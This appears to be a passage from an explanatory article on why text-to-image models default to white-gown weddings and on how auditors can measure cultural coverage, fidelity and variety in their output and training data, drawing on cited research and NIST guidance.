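# Cultural coverage in text-to-image models: why "a wedding" comes out in one style, and how to audit for it

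## How an image generator arrives at a picture of a wedding

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a new picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. They learn to do this from very large collections of captioned images, which also influence what they draw when a prompt leaves details open. Weddings, for example, vary around the world. Couples marry in red silk beside a fire, in a white kimono at a shrine, in hand-woven cloth and coral beads before two seated families, or in ordinary clothes at a registry office. But a prompt for "a wedding" that specifies none of these can repeatedly produce the same bride in the same white gown.

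The GDELT Project, which monitors news media worldwide, made an early, informal observation of this in a blog post titled *Generative Image AI*, probably published in late 2023. The project asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator at the time, for "a beautiful wedding" and got a bride in white and a groom in a tuxedo. The post shows only a few pictures and gives no counts, so it illustrates the complaint but does not measure how common the pattern is.

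Some causes of the white gown arise in data and training, months before a user makes a request, and others arise in the seconds after it.

### Before the request: pictures, captions, training

Training begins with pairs of images and captions, and developers differ in how much they disclose about them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) mentions only a mix of publicly available and licensed sources. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) gives a much fuller account of a current model's data. The team started with about 10 billion pairs from large open datasets and kept about 1.3 billion. Automatic filters removed images that were too small, blurred, badly exposed or watermarked. A program also scored each image for attractiveness, and the pass mark rose from 4.5 in the earliest training stage to 6.5 in the last. The team then searched for near-copies, kept the best image from each group,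 and capped very large clusters such as stock photos. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that leading systems commonly filter their data in stages like this.

None of these filters selects images by culture, but they could still affect which cultures' weddings remain in the data. A studio portrait of a bride in a white gown will clear an attractiveness threshold, while a dim phone picture of a courtyard ceremony may not. Removing near-copies reduces the number of repeated stock photos, but it leaves in ten thousand photos of different white-gown weddings because they are not copies of one another.

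Developers also rewrite the captions. For *Lens* (2026), a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) wrote a long English caption for each of about 800 million images. The captioning instructions in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) ask for a complete description of visible subjects, attributes, actions and scenes. This produces accurate captions, but they could leave out the name of a tradition. A photograph that its owner posted as "Shinto wedding, Tokyo" might enter training as a woman in a white kimono and hood beside a man in a dark kimono, under a red parasol, without the words "Shinto wedding" that a later user would type. A good captioning model may recognise the ceremony and name it. Google's developers guarded against such losses in *Imagen 3* (2024) by keeping each image's original caption alongside the machine-written ones.

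The Mage team added images of rare objects and concepts, and sampled the most common ones less often during training. The final collection was still long-tailed, with a few subjects appearing in very many images and many subjects appearing in few. This kind of balancing helps a wedding tradition only if the developers' labels distinguish it from weddings in general.

The training itself is a guessing exercise. Khan, Chen and Song (2026), in *Draw and Tell*, set out the version that many current models use. Call the image *x*₀ (strictly, a compressed numerical version of it) and some random noise *ε*. The developers blend the two in a proportion *s* between 0 and 1:

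*x*ₛ = (1 − *s*) · *x*₀ + *s* · *ε*

The network receives the blend, the value of *s* and the caption, and must predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Moving in the opposite direction leads from noise to an image.

Training usually penalizes a wrong guess by its squared error, so the best guess is an average over all the training images that fit the blend and the caption, and common images count for more than rare ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 images with the caption "a wedding" contain a white gown. A perfectly trained model, sampled without further adjustments, would then draw the gown about 90 times in 100, so the imbalance in the data is enough to make the output lopsided. If such a model draws the gown 99 times in 100, something other than the proportions in the data must account for the difference.

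The last part of training may be one reason weddings come out in one style. The Mage team trained on successively smaller and cleaner sets, from 1.2 billion pairs down to 150 million, and finished with reinforcement learning. In that stage, other models scored the generator's pictures for legible lettering, visual appeal and agreement with the prompt, and training favoured whatever scored well. Each picture was scored separately, so the scores did not reward variety across a batch of wedding pictures.

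In *DiffusionWorldViewer*, De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023) call the outcome of all these choices the model's "worldview". The metaphor is loose, but the point behind it is useful. Data and training fix the range of pictures a model can produce, and the prompt only selects from that range.

### After the request: from two words to a picture

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step called prompt revision. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of a request for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf. The revised prompt adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a page about DALL-E 3 (a model the company retired in March 2026), shows a six-word prompt for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline expanded into a paragraph with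 a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

For "a wedding", a revision might add a flowing white gown. It might also add a tradition the user had not thought of, since Microsoft lists more diverse images as one aim of revising prompts. Either way, the image model receives a more specific request than the user wrote. Both companies return the rewritten text to developers in a field named `revised_prompt`, so an auditor can see what changed.

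Next, a text encoder converts the words into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for related meanings. The encoder is often a language model (Mage-Flow uses one from the Qwen family) with its own training data, so it has its own associations for the word "wedding".

The model then starts with pure noise and removes it by repeating the guess it practised in training, often for a few dozen steps; Khan and colleagues use 28. The picture's broad features form early. In the three models that *CAST* (2026) examines, the main layout is visible after about 11 to 21 per cent of the run. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal state partway through. By step 6 of 28, it could answer many questions about layout, lighting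 and viewpoint. Its answers about clothing, hair and colour improved considerably at later steps, which suggests that those details settle later.

According to *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025), the model cannot revise a layout once it has formed. If that holds for weddings, the model draws the aisle and the rows of chairs before the lace on the gown, and a picture that starts with an aisle cannot easily become one of a couple seated on the ground beside a fire.

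At every step a setting known as guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It can do the latter because the developers blank out the caption in a portion of the training samples, 10 per cent in Khan and colleagues' case. The sampler combines the two:

*v* = *v*(empty) + *w* · [*v*(prompt) − *v*(empty)]

With *w* = 1, the formula returns the prediction for the prompt. Khan and colleagues set *w* to 4, which puts the result four times as far from the empty-prompt prediction as the prompt's own prediction is. The pictures then match the prompt more closely but usually vary less.

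### What the prompt leaves open

A prompt can mention a wedding without describing the clothes, place or guests, but an image generator has to decide what to show for each. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model fills in details missing from the prompt using patterns in its training data. The paper gives the harmless example of "a photo of flowers", which leaves colour, shape and background open. "A wedding" leaves open the dress, setting, guests, objects and the act in progress, which together make up nearly everything that distinguishes one tradition from another.

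The model also cannot decline a prompt for lack of information. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that text-to-image models always return a picture, even when the prompt contains terms unknown to the model.

The usual quality checks do not catch the problem. Kasaei and Rohban (2025) observe in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* that most evaluations test whether the things in the prompt appear in the picture, but not what the model has added. Their example is a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white, which fully satisfies the prompt "a wedding cake". A white-gown wedding likewise satisfies the prompt "a wedding", even if the model produces one every time.

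When the prompt is held constant, the starting noise is the main thing that varies from run to run, and different noise leads to a different picture. Each run is like a draw from a bag whose contents nobody can inspect directly. One picture of a white gown therefore reveals very little about what a system usually produces, and any finding about that has to rest on a count across many pictures.

### Terms for describing the output

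A *tradition* is a recognisable way of holding an event, with its own dress, objects, setting and acts. A country usually has several. An *unspecified prompt* names no country, culture or tradition.

The *default* is what a system draws most often for an unspecified prompt. If 83 of 100 pictures for "a wedding" contain a bride in a white gown in a church or garden, that is the system's default. (Simonen and colleagues use "default images" for something else, near-identical pictures that turn up across many unrelated prompts.)

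*Coverage* is how many of the traditions on a stated list appear in the output, and in what shares. If the list has twenty wedding traditions and the same 100 pictures contain three of them, in shares of 83%, 12% and 5%, the coverage is three out of twenty, very unevenly spread. The figure depends on the list, so the list has to be stated.

*Fidelity* is how correctly a picture shows the tradition the user asked for. If a prompt for a Shinto wedding produces an attractive picture of a shrine gate and a bride in a red Chinese qipao, the picture has low fidelity.

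*Variety* is how much the pictures for one prompt differ in ways that matter. Fifty pictures of a Yoruba wedding have variety if some show the groom prostrating himself before the bride's parents, others show a relative reading out the letter of proposal, and others show the guests dancing in matching cloth. Different camera angles of the same seated couple don't count as variety.

*Flattening* reduces a culture to a few markers that recur whatever the subject. Many Hindu brides in Kerala wear cream and gold, but a model that flattens Indian culture gives a Kerala bride a red dress, marigolds and a domed palace. It puts the same marigolds and palace into pictures of an Indian breakfast and an Indian office. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a related sense, for models that blur the distinctions between countries.

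### Three failures that need separate tests

The complaint that a generator "only does Western weddings" can refer to any of three faults. The first is absence, where a tradition never appears unless the user names it. The second is error, where the system draws a named tradition wrongly. The third is repetition, where the system draws a named tradition correctly but in the same way every time. A system can have one of these faults without the others.

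Suppose an auditor gives two prompts to three systems, a hundred times each. The figures are invented.

| | "a wedding": pictures showing a Hindu wedding | "a Hindu wedding": correct pictures | Correct pictures that repeat one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 19 of 95 |
| System B | 12 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 3 of 15 |
| System C | 12 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 93 of 95 |

System A's fault is absence. A user who types only "a wedding" never sees a Hindu one, although the system can draw Hindu weddings well and in many forms. A complete lack of such images in its training data therefore cannot be the explanation. System B's fault is error. The red cloth and garlands make its Hindu weddings recognisable, but the couple stands at an altar and there is no fire. System C's fault is repetition. It draws the fire, canopy and garlands correctly, but it shows the same couple in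 the same pose from one picture to the next, even though Hindu weddings differ between regions such as Gujarat and Bengal.

An auditor who ran only the second prompt and counted correct pictures would pass A and C. With only the first prompt, the auditor would pass B and C, and would rank B, which gets the ceremony wrong, above A, which gets it right.

The same fix would also have different effects on these faults. A prompt reviser that added "Hindu" to some of the bare requests would immediately help System A's users. In System B it would mostly produce more wrong pictures, and in System C it would produce more copies of a scene users have already seen.

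## Deciding what the audit should show

Before generating any pictures, an auditor has to choose which harm to look for, what to compare the output with, and which traditions to count. Two auditors who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same pictures.

### Which harm is at issue

*I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) covers five types of harm: stereotyping, disparagement (showing a group as lesser), dehumanization, erasure and unequal quality of service. An audit of wedding images will mostly deal with three of them.

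Erasure means leaving a group out, which a coverage count will show. Unequal quality of service means a product works less well for some people than for others. For example, a couple in Lagos might need six attempts to get a usable picture of their own ceremony, while a couple in Ohio needs one. To check for this, the auditor should test fidelity with prompts that name the tradition. Checking for stereotyping, which overlaps with flattening, requires comparing many pictures.

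Another harm affects people who never use the generator. Users post generated pictures online and developers collect training pictures from the web, so new models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), a volume of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, covers this risk. A model trained too heavily on generated data can lose some of the variety in the original data, a failure called model collapse, and uniform output can make the loss worse.

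Training on generated pictures could make a model's output less varied. In the earlier invented example, 90 of 100 wedding photographs contain a white gown, and the generator draws one 99 times in 100. If generated pictures come to fill half of the next training set, the gown's share rises from 90 per cent to 94.5, and everything else falls from 10 per cent to 5.5. NIST presents this loss of variety, known as model collapse, as a possibility. An auditor can't detect it from one system's output and would need to know how many generated pictures the developers trained on.

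### What affected users have said

Ghosh and her or his co-authors' evidence concerns faces, not weddings, and an old model, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The researchers generated 50 pictures from a prompt asking for a photo of a person, and 133 people recruited online each picked 20 and ranked them by how closely they matched what the person had expected. The picture most often placed near the top was only 40th of 50 in similarity to the rest of the batch. One of the three most typical pictures was picked by 74 people, and 39 of them ranked it last.

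Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 14 users about pictures of their own nationality or gender. A man from India saw mostly rural people. He thought this made sense for a system that follows majorities, but he had hoped for one or two pictures in 50 to show urban life like his own. A proportional sample would have included about 17, since roughly a third of Indians live in towns and cities.

A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but none of the 50 showed anyone like her. "We're small but we're there," she said. Matching the population's proportions would not reliably fix this. If a group makes up 1 per cent of a population, a generator that showed it at exactly that rate would still leave it out of about 60 per cent of 50-image batches.

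At one of the community workshops described in *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025), a Rohingya participant from Myanmar had a different complaint. He had tried almost every AI platform for pictures of his own culture, using explicit prompts, and kept getting the wrong faces and objects. The researchers call this erasure too. An auditor should classify it as a fidelity problem, because a coverage count for "a wedding" would not reveal it.

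These accounts show what people object to, but they come from too few interviewees to tell how many people object. The accounts also show that users can judge a generator by different standards, which an auditor has to turn into numbers.

### What to compare the output with

A reference distribution is the set of shares that an auditor compares the output with. The obvious candidates are equal shares for every tradition, shares of world population, shares among the product's users, and the real frequency of each ceremony. The table below uses invented figures and only five traditions. The auditor allows a gap of up to 15, where the gap is the number of pictures in 100 that would have to show a different tradition for the output to match the reference.

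| | Output | Equal shares | World population | Product's users | Ceremonies held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-gown wedding | 60 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| Hindu wedding | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Chinese tea ceremony | 10 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Muslim nikah | 10 | 20 | 25 | 8 | 18 |
| Yoruba wedding | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap | | 40 | 30 | 5 | 11 |
| Verdict | | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

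Equal shares suit an audit of whether a system shows the range of human weddings, but the result depends on how the auditor divides the list. If the auditor splits white-gown weddings into church, garden and beach weddings, with 20 pictures each, the list now has seven entries and an equal share is about 14 pictures. The gap falls from 40 to 18, although no picture has changed.

Weighting each tradition by how many people worldwide hold it makes small communities nearly vanish. Weighting by share of users makes sense for a company that wants to please its customers, but outsiders rarely have the figures, and the standard can be circular. If a product serves Yoruba users badly and they leave, the target share of Yoruba weddings falls.

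A target based on how often each kind of ceremony takes place comes closest to describing what weddings look like today. It would include more white gowns than a target based on population, because many brides in China and Japan wear one for at least part of the day. Good figures are hard to find, because marriage registers seldom record what kind of ceremony a couple had.

NIST notes in a footnote that when the possible harm is a disparity between groups, people may disagree about the right baseline, and therefore about whether the disparity is a harm at all. In its examples, the agency avoids this disagreement by comparing people's situation with what it would have been without any AI system. That comparison is little help here, because a Yoruba couple who receive a picture of a white gown may be no worse off than if the generator did not exist, and still have a fair complaint about how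 well it serves them compared with other customers.

It is safest to choose the reference before seeing any output, explain why it suits the harm being audited, and report the result under at least one other reference. For small communities, a minimum works better than a proportion. An auditor could require every tradition on the list to appear at least once in 500 pictures. A tradition that makes up 1 per cent of the model's output would meet that requirement more than 99 per cent of the time.

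### Countries and traditions

Many researchers use countries or languages to stand for cultures. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023) tested six early models with 200 concepts, including "wedding", in ten languages. They translated all or part of the prompt, or added a nationality to the English version. For one measure, they used an image-reading model to label each picture with a country. This measure can show whether a prompt in Hindi changes the picture, but a batch of identical north Indian Hindu weddings could get a perfect score for India.

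India has many other kinds of wedding. A Sikh couple walks four times around the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture. At a Bengali Hindu wedding, the bride's relatives carry her around the groom on a low wooden seat while she hides her face behind betel leaves. Tamil Hindu, Muslim and Christian weddings differ again, and so do those of the Khasi and Naga peoples in the north-east.

"A Nigerian wedding" is just as broad. An Igbo bride carries a cup of palm wine through the guests to find her groom, while a Hausa marriage usually follows Muslim rites. Many Nigerian couples hold both a traditional ceremony and a church wedding with a white gown, so an auditor would be wrong to treat every white gown as foreign to Nigeria.

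Suppose 97 of 100 pictures for "an Indian wedding" show a north Indian Hindu ceremony and three show a Sikh one. An auditor who checks only the country would count all 100 as correct, while one who checks against a list of eight Indian traditions would find only two of them.

The loss also affects people whose culture differs from their country's majority. A Canadian man of Asian descent told Ghosh and colleagues that none of the pictures of Canadians resembled him, and an Argentinian man found his country's Black and brown people missing from the pictures. Some traditions cross borders, such as Sikh weddings, which take place in both Amritsar and Vancouver, and the Rohingya have no state of their own.

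Countries are still useful for finding population figures and recruiting participants, and users do type "an Indian wedding", so an auditor can group results by country while counting traditions within each one. The list should also state a period. An Egyptian woman in the same interviews objected that the model seemed stuck in the age of the pharaohs, and an auditor who accepts any recognisably Egyptian scene would miss that problem.

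### Building the list with people who hold the traditions

An auditor can draft a list from reference works, but it will have gaps. Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of culture in generative AI and listed the features that researchers had used to represent culture. Ten of the studies covered food and eight covered clothing, but only four covered festivals or traditions. Workshop participants who saw the list added gait, hairstyles, tribal marks and gestures such as bowing and kneeling. Gestures matter a great deal at weddings, where an image can show the right Yoruba cloth but the wrong person kneeling.

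For each tradition, the auditor can ask several people from it what they call the ceremony, what would identify it in a single picture, what varies between families, and what would be plainly wrong. These people should also say which neighbouring traditions the draft has missed. An entry for an Igbo wedding might list wine-carrying as a strong sign, coral beads as common but shared with other peoples, and the colour of the cloth as a family's choice. If a Catholic from Enugu and an older villager disagree about what is essential, the entry should record both answers.

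One person per tradition is too few. Ghosh and colleagues had only one or two participants from each country and declined to treat them as spokespeople for their cultures. Recruitment also shapes the answers. In *Back to the Communities*, 29 of the 34 workshop participants described themselves as experts, and all of them spoke English. The people who know a village ceremony best may not speak English or consider themselves experts.

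Several participants, especially specialists in cultural studies, warned Kiden and colleagues against turning the list into a universal test. The list's meaning depends on what the pictures are for and who assesses them. Others feared that researchers would take a community's knowledge without giving the community any control over the result. The auditor should therefore consult people both before and after the test, and let a community decline to take part. Once the auditor and the people consulted have agreed on the list, the auditor should add categories for mixed ceremonies and for pictures that fit no entry, then finalize the list before generating pictures.

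### Whether having a default is a fault

A developer could object that the audit holds a generator to an impossible standard, because a picture of a wedding has to show some particular kind of wedding and the user has not said which. On this view, the system should draw the kind that is most common in its data or where the user lives.

Participants from outside the industry, in workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, saw that the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs in the North American style. Most considered this a problem. Some agreed that an ambiguous request needs a default but did not think it should always be Western.

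The objection is much weaker for a hundred pictures than for one, because each picture must show one ceremony but they need not all show the same one. Following the data does not justify repeating one ceremony either. If 90 per cent of the wedding pictures in the data showed white gowns, a generator that matched that share would still leave the gown out of about ten pictures in 100. The data also reflect who posts pictures online and which ones the developers keep. Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, was trained on image-text pairs in English.

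Location is a better guide in some cases, and workshop participants suggested using it. A user in Seoul who asks for a wedding may well want a Korean one. But knowing that a user is in India doesn't tell the generator which Indian tradition to draw, and a user in Toronto may be planning a Sikh wedding. A generator that always drew the local majority would replace one worldwide default with many national ones, which is what the Canadian and Argentinian interviewees disliked.

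Participants also proposed that a system show pictures from several cultural settings and let the user choose. A user who wanted four versions of a white-gown wedding would then get fewer, but the loss is small when a product returns four pictures at once. If 80 of 100 users want the gown, a set of four gowns makes the other 20 retype their request every time. A set with two gowns and two other ceremonies spares some of those 20 the retyping and still gives the 80 two pictures to choose from.

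Variety can also be wrong for the request, as when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024. Showing a range of traditions is easiest to justify when the prompt neither states nor implies a particular one.

A default is therefore a fault only when it takes a larger share than a stated and defensible reference allows, or when users cannot get anything else by asking. The auditor can word the claim so that the pictures could disprove it: "For the English prompt 'a wedding', with no location given, this system draws white-gown weddings at least 15 percentage points more often than couples hold them." A reader who prefers equal shares as the reference can then see exactly where they disagree with the auditor.

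### What official guidance asks for

NIST's Generative AI Profile lists "harmful bias or homogenization" among 12 risks. It defines undesired homogenization as skewed and overly uniform output, such as repetitive styles and less diverse content. Its examples of bias in image generators are pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges that underrepresent women, racial minorities or people with disabilities. A hundred identical wedding images would fit the definition of homogenization, although NIST does not use that example.

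NIST suggests testing with "low-context" prompts such as "leader", and "a wedding" is another. It also suggests that developers work with communities to identify affected groups and develop measures, and that they assess how generated content might affect different cultural groups. Its other suggestions include checking how balanced the training data are and what proportion is synthetic, and documenting the assumptions behind any benchmark. None of these actions comes with a pass mark or a reference distribution, so a company could follow all of them and still have to decide what proportion of white gowns is acceptable.

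The guidance is voluntary, and its future is uncertain. The Profile is a companion to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the agency is revising. In July 2025, the White House directed NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. NIST (2026) still listed this task in slides from March. The instruction doesn't name the Profile, so it is unclear what will happen to the section on bias and homogenization. The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which includes news from April 2026, still lists the 2024 Profile and no replacement.

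## Examining the training data

After fixing the list of traditions, the auditor can examine the system, starting with its training images. Nobody can look through a billion images, and hardly any are labeled by country, let alone tradition. Researchers therefore rely on clues such as captions and web addresses, all of which are incomplete.

### An early count

Researchers were concerned about where training pictures come from before today's image generators existed. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google examined ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections widely used to train classifiers (programs that name what a picture shows). They identified a country for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. Of those, more than 32 per cent came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied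 60 per cent. China supplied 1 per cent and India 2 per cent. In ImageNet, about 45 per cent came from the United States.

To see whether this mattered, the team asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched labels such as "bridegroom" and came from a community they identified with. Two existing classifiers, one trained on each collection, gave the correct label much lower scores on these pictures than on the standard test images. The ImageNet classifier was likely to label the Hyderabad bridegrooms as chain mail, and it labeled others as academic gowns or vestments.

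When the researchers checked which part of each picture had most influenced the wrong label, it was the man's face in every case they looked at, so unfamiliar clothing may not explain the errors. The study found both skewed data and poor recognition, but it did not prove that one caused the other, because the researchers did not retrain a classifier on a more balanced collection.

The result is also about recognising bridegrooms rather than drawing them, but it matters for generators because developers use recognition models to caption and filter training pictures. If a captioning model made the same mistake, it would label a Hyderabad bridegroom as a man in armour, and a generator trained on such captions could learn the error.

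### From a caption to a country

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied collections closer to those behind image generators. Their three English datasets were Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. The first is a cleaned-up version of the data behind early releases of Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose 20 common things, including "house", "road" and "wedding dress", and sampled up to a million image-caption pairs for each from every dataset. They then put the pairs through four steps:

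1. **Extract.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks out any place named in the caption. It has to tell Buffalo the city from buffalo the animal, and it ignores continents and vague regions such as "Mediterranean".
2. **Retrieve.** A program looks up the name in GeoNames, a gazetteer (a directory of places), and returns the ten closest entries with their countries.
3. **Predict.** Gemini reads the caption again alongside those entries and names a country. For "Cambridge", it needs the rest of the caption to choose between England and Massachusetts.
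4. **Check.** A small classifier examines the image and discards the pair if the object is not visible.

The researchers tested the first three steps on 5,000 real captions that they had labelled by hand. Of the countries the method named, 91 per cent were correct (its precision), and it found 93 per cent of the countries it should have found (its recall). On about 1,700 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP, including Botswana and Tajikistan, precision was 95 per cent and recall was 91 per cent. This second test matters for a cultural audit because a method that missed such countries would make any dataset look skewed.

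The image check also did well on wedding dresses, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92 even for countries absent from its training examples. However, the score measures agreement with crowd workers, who had to decide what counts as a wedding dress. When one worker marked an image as containing no wedding dress, another agreed only 69 per cent of the time. If a worker did not recognise a red and gold sari as bridal wear, that worker's label would have trained the classifier to discard it.

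Across the three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 per cent of the captions that named a place. African countries accounted for 3.8 per cent and South American countries for 1.8 per cent. A country's frequency in the data had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of its economy (GDP), where 1 would be a perfect match. In Re-LAION, the correlation was 0.84 with GDP but only 0.26 with population, so a populous country with a small economy is likely to have few pictures.

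### What the "wedding dress" captions show

In Re-LAION, 85.9 per cent of the captions containing "wedding dress" name no place. Out of 10,000 such captions, 1,410 name a place. The table shows these divided by continent, using the shares that Basu and colleagues report.

| | Share of located "wedding dress" captions | Number per 10,000 captions | Average share across all 20 things |
|---|---|---|---|
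| Europe | 30.7% | 433 | 30.8% |
| Asia | 30.4% | 429 | 16.7% |
| North America | 28.3% | 399 | 42.8% |
| Oceania | 6.1% | 86 | 4.4% |
| Africa | 4.2% | 59 | 3.7% |
| South America | 0.3% | 4 | 1.6% |

Fifteen countries account for 1,221 of the 1,410 located captions (86.6 per cent), and all other countries account for the remaining 189. Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounts for 59 captions, and South America accounts for four.

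More surprisingly, Asia's share is almost twice as high for wedding dresses as for the average item on the list, and slightly above North America's. This gives little support to the idea that the white gown dominates because the pictures come overwhelmingly from America. But the figures have several weaknesses.

The largest group in the table is the 85.9 per cent of captions that name no place. Only 429 captions in 10,000, or 4.3 per cent, name a place in Asia. If every caption without a place belonged to an Asian picture, Asia's share would be 90.2 per cent. The true share is somewhere between, and the captions that name a place may be a poor guide to it, because people tend to mention a place when they expect readers to find it notable. A shop in Ohio might write "lace wedding dress with train", while a photographer abroad might write "traditional Nigerian wedding dress". If that habit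 is common, Western pictures are overrepresented among the captions without a place, and the table overstates how varied the data are.

Analysing the pictures themselves can't yet fill this gap. The researchers tested GeoCLIP, a program that estimates where a photograph was taken, on wedding-dress images whose captions had already been matched to a country. It identified the right country for 30 per cent of them and the right continent for 43 per cent. Large commercial models may do better, but the researchers had no reliable way to check them on web images of unknown origin.

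Searching for "wedding dress" will also miss many images because their captions use other names for the clothes. The sample leaves out a caption such as "bride in a red lehenga, Jaipur", even though an English speaker may call a lehenga a wedding dress. It also leaves out captions that mention only a shiromuku, the white kimono of a Shinto bride, or aso oke, the hand-woven cloth of a Yoruba wedding. The researchers deliberately avoided broad categories such as food and festivals, which take different forms in different cultures, but wedding clothes arguably do too.

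Geographic coverage also depends on the language of the captions. The team studied captions in Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi as well, leaving out any item with fewer than 1,000 captions in a language. "Wedding dress" fell below that limit in Greek and Hindi. Across all the items, South America's share of located captions rises from 1.6 per cent in Re-LAION's English captions to 26.4 per cent in its Spanish ones. So the web has many more South American pictures than the English figures suggest, but training a model only on English captions leaves them out.

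A photograph's country also doesn't establish which wedding tradition it shows. A caption that mentions China may come from a factory selling white gowns worldwide, and one that mentions Tokyo may describe a couple in a Western-style chapel. Asia's 30.4 per cent could therefore include mostly white gowns or very few.

Nor does a larger number of pictures guarantee more variety among them. Basu and colleagues measured the variety of each country's images with an effective number, the number of equally common types that would give the same variety. For roads, Norway had 715 images and an effective number of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 images and an effective number of 14.0. Most of the Norwegian pictures showed roads in scenic landscapes, whereas the Mexican ones also included people and cars. For wedding dresses, the correlation between a country's number of images and their variety was a moderate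 0.46. (The researchers also generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, and these covered much less of each country's variety than the real ones.)

There is therefore good evidence that English captions about wedding dresses seldom mention Africa or South America. This evidence does not establish what share of the pictures show a white gown. An auditor needs that number to tell whether a generator is copying an imbalance in its data or adding to it.

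### Counting traditions directly

With an open dataset, an auditor can get closer to that number by starting from the list of traditions instead of a list of countries. This takes two kinds of search, one for common traditions and one for rare ones.

A random sample is enough to measure common traditions. The auditor draws 400 images whose captions contain "wedding", "bride" or "groom", in every language in the training data, and asks people who know the listed traditions to sort them. If 90 per cent show a white gown, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. This method also covers images whose captions name no place or tradition, because people judge the picture.

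A random sample will usually miss rare traditions. If one wedding picture in 1,000 shows a Khasi ceremony, a sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none. The auditor can look for these traditions by searching captions for the names of ceremonies, garments and objects, using the spellings and scripts that people from the tradition suggest. Some terms need a second word, since most pictures of saris aren't of weddings. Someone from the tradition should then check a sample of the results, because a caption can include the search term even when the picture doesn't show the tradition.

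The auditor should report the number of pictures that show a tradition separately from the number whose captions name it. If a dataset holds 5,000 pictures of Shinto weddings but only 300 captions identify them as Shinto, adding the name to more captions might help more than adding photographs.

### What filtering removes

Many of the pictures in these datasets had passed a filter before Basu and colleagues counted them. LAION and DataComp began as larger collections of web images and captions, and their developers discarded most of the pairs. A common tool for this is CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into embeddings. To remove captions that have little to do with their pictures, the filter keeps a pair only if the similarity between its two embeddings is above a threshold.

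In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) tested which pairs this filter removes. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, set the threshold to keep the top 30 per cent, and compared pass rates across groups.

English captions made up 35.5 per cent of the sample checked for language, and 48 per cent of them passed. The overall pass rate was 30 per cent, which implies that only about 20 per cent of the other captions passed and that the English share rose to about 57 per cent. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Among the other languages, Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French passed most often.

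Images hosted on servers in Western countries also passed the filter more often, and the websites with the lowest pass rates mostly had addresses associated with non-Western countries. The researchers call it "exclusion amplification" when a group that is already scarce in the raw data also loses a larger share of its pictures to the filter.

In an invented example, a dataset contains 900 pictures of white-gown weddings with English captions and 100 pictures of Yoruba weddings with captions in Yoruba. If 48 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second pass the filter, 432 white-gown pictures and 20 Yoruba ones remain. The Yoruba share falls from 10 per cent to 4.4 per cent, even though nobody intended to remove Yoruba weddings.

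The audit does not rule out other explanations. When the researchers looked only at English text, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and did not appear in every comparison, so language accounts for part of it. Websites in some countries may also have more careful image descriptions, which would raise their pass rates even with an unbiased filter. The results for faces were less consistent than those for places. When the researchers used CLIP's own embeddings to group faces by race, the filter removed images in the Asian group most often, but it removed those in the White group more often than those in the Latino or Black groups.

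Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category of website. Hong and colleagues did not study weddings, but this gap could affect them. Stock agencies write literal captions, such as "bride in white dress holding bouquet", which match their pictures closely. A family posting its own photographs may write "Our big day!", which would match a wedding, a graduation or a house move about equally well. Traditions that appear online mainly in family albums would then lose more pictures than those that sell well as stock.

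An auditor could check this by searching DataComp's unfiltered pool, which is public, for each listed tradition and recording what percentage of the matching pairs pass the filter. If 30 per cent of English captions containing "wedding" pass, but only 15 per cent of English captions containing "nikah", the filter has halved the relative share of Muslim weddings. Comparing captions from the same kind of website would help separate the effect of the tradition from that of the caption's style.

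### When the dataset is closed

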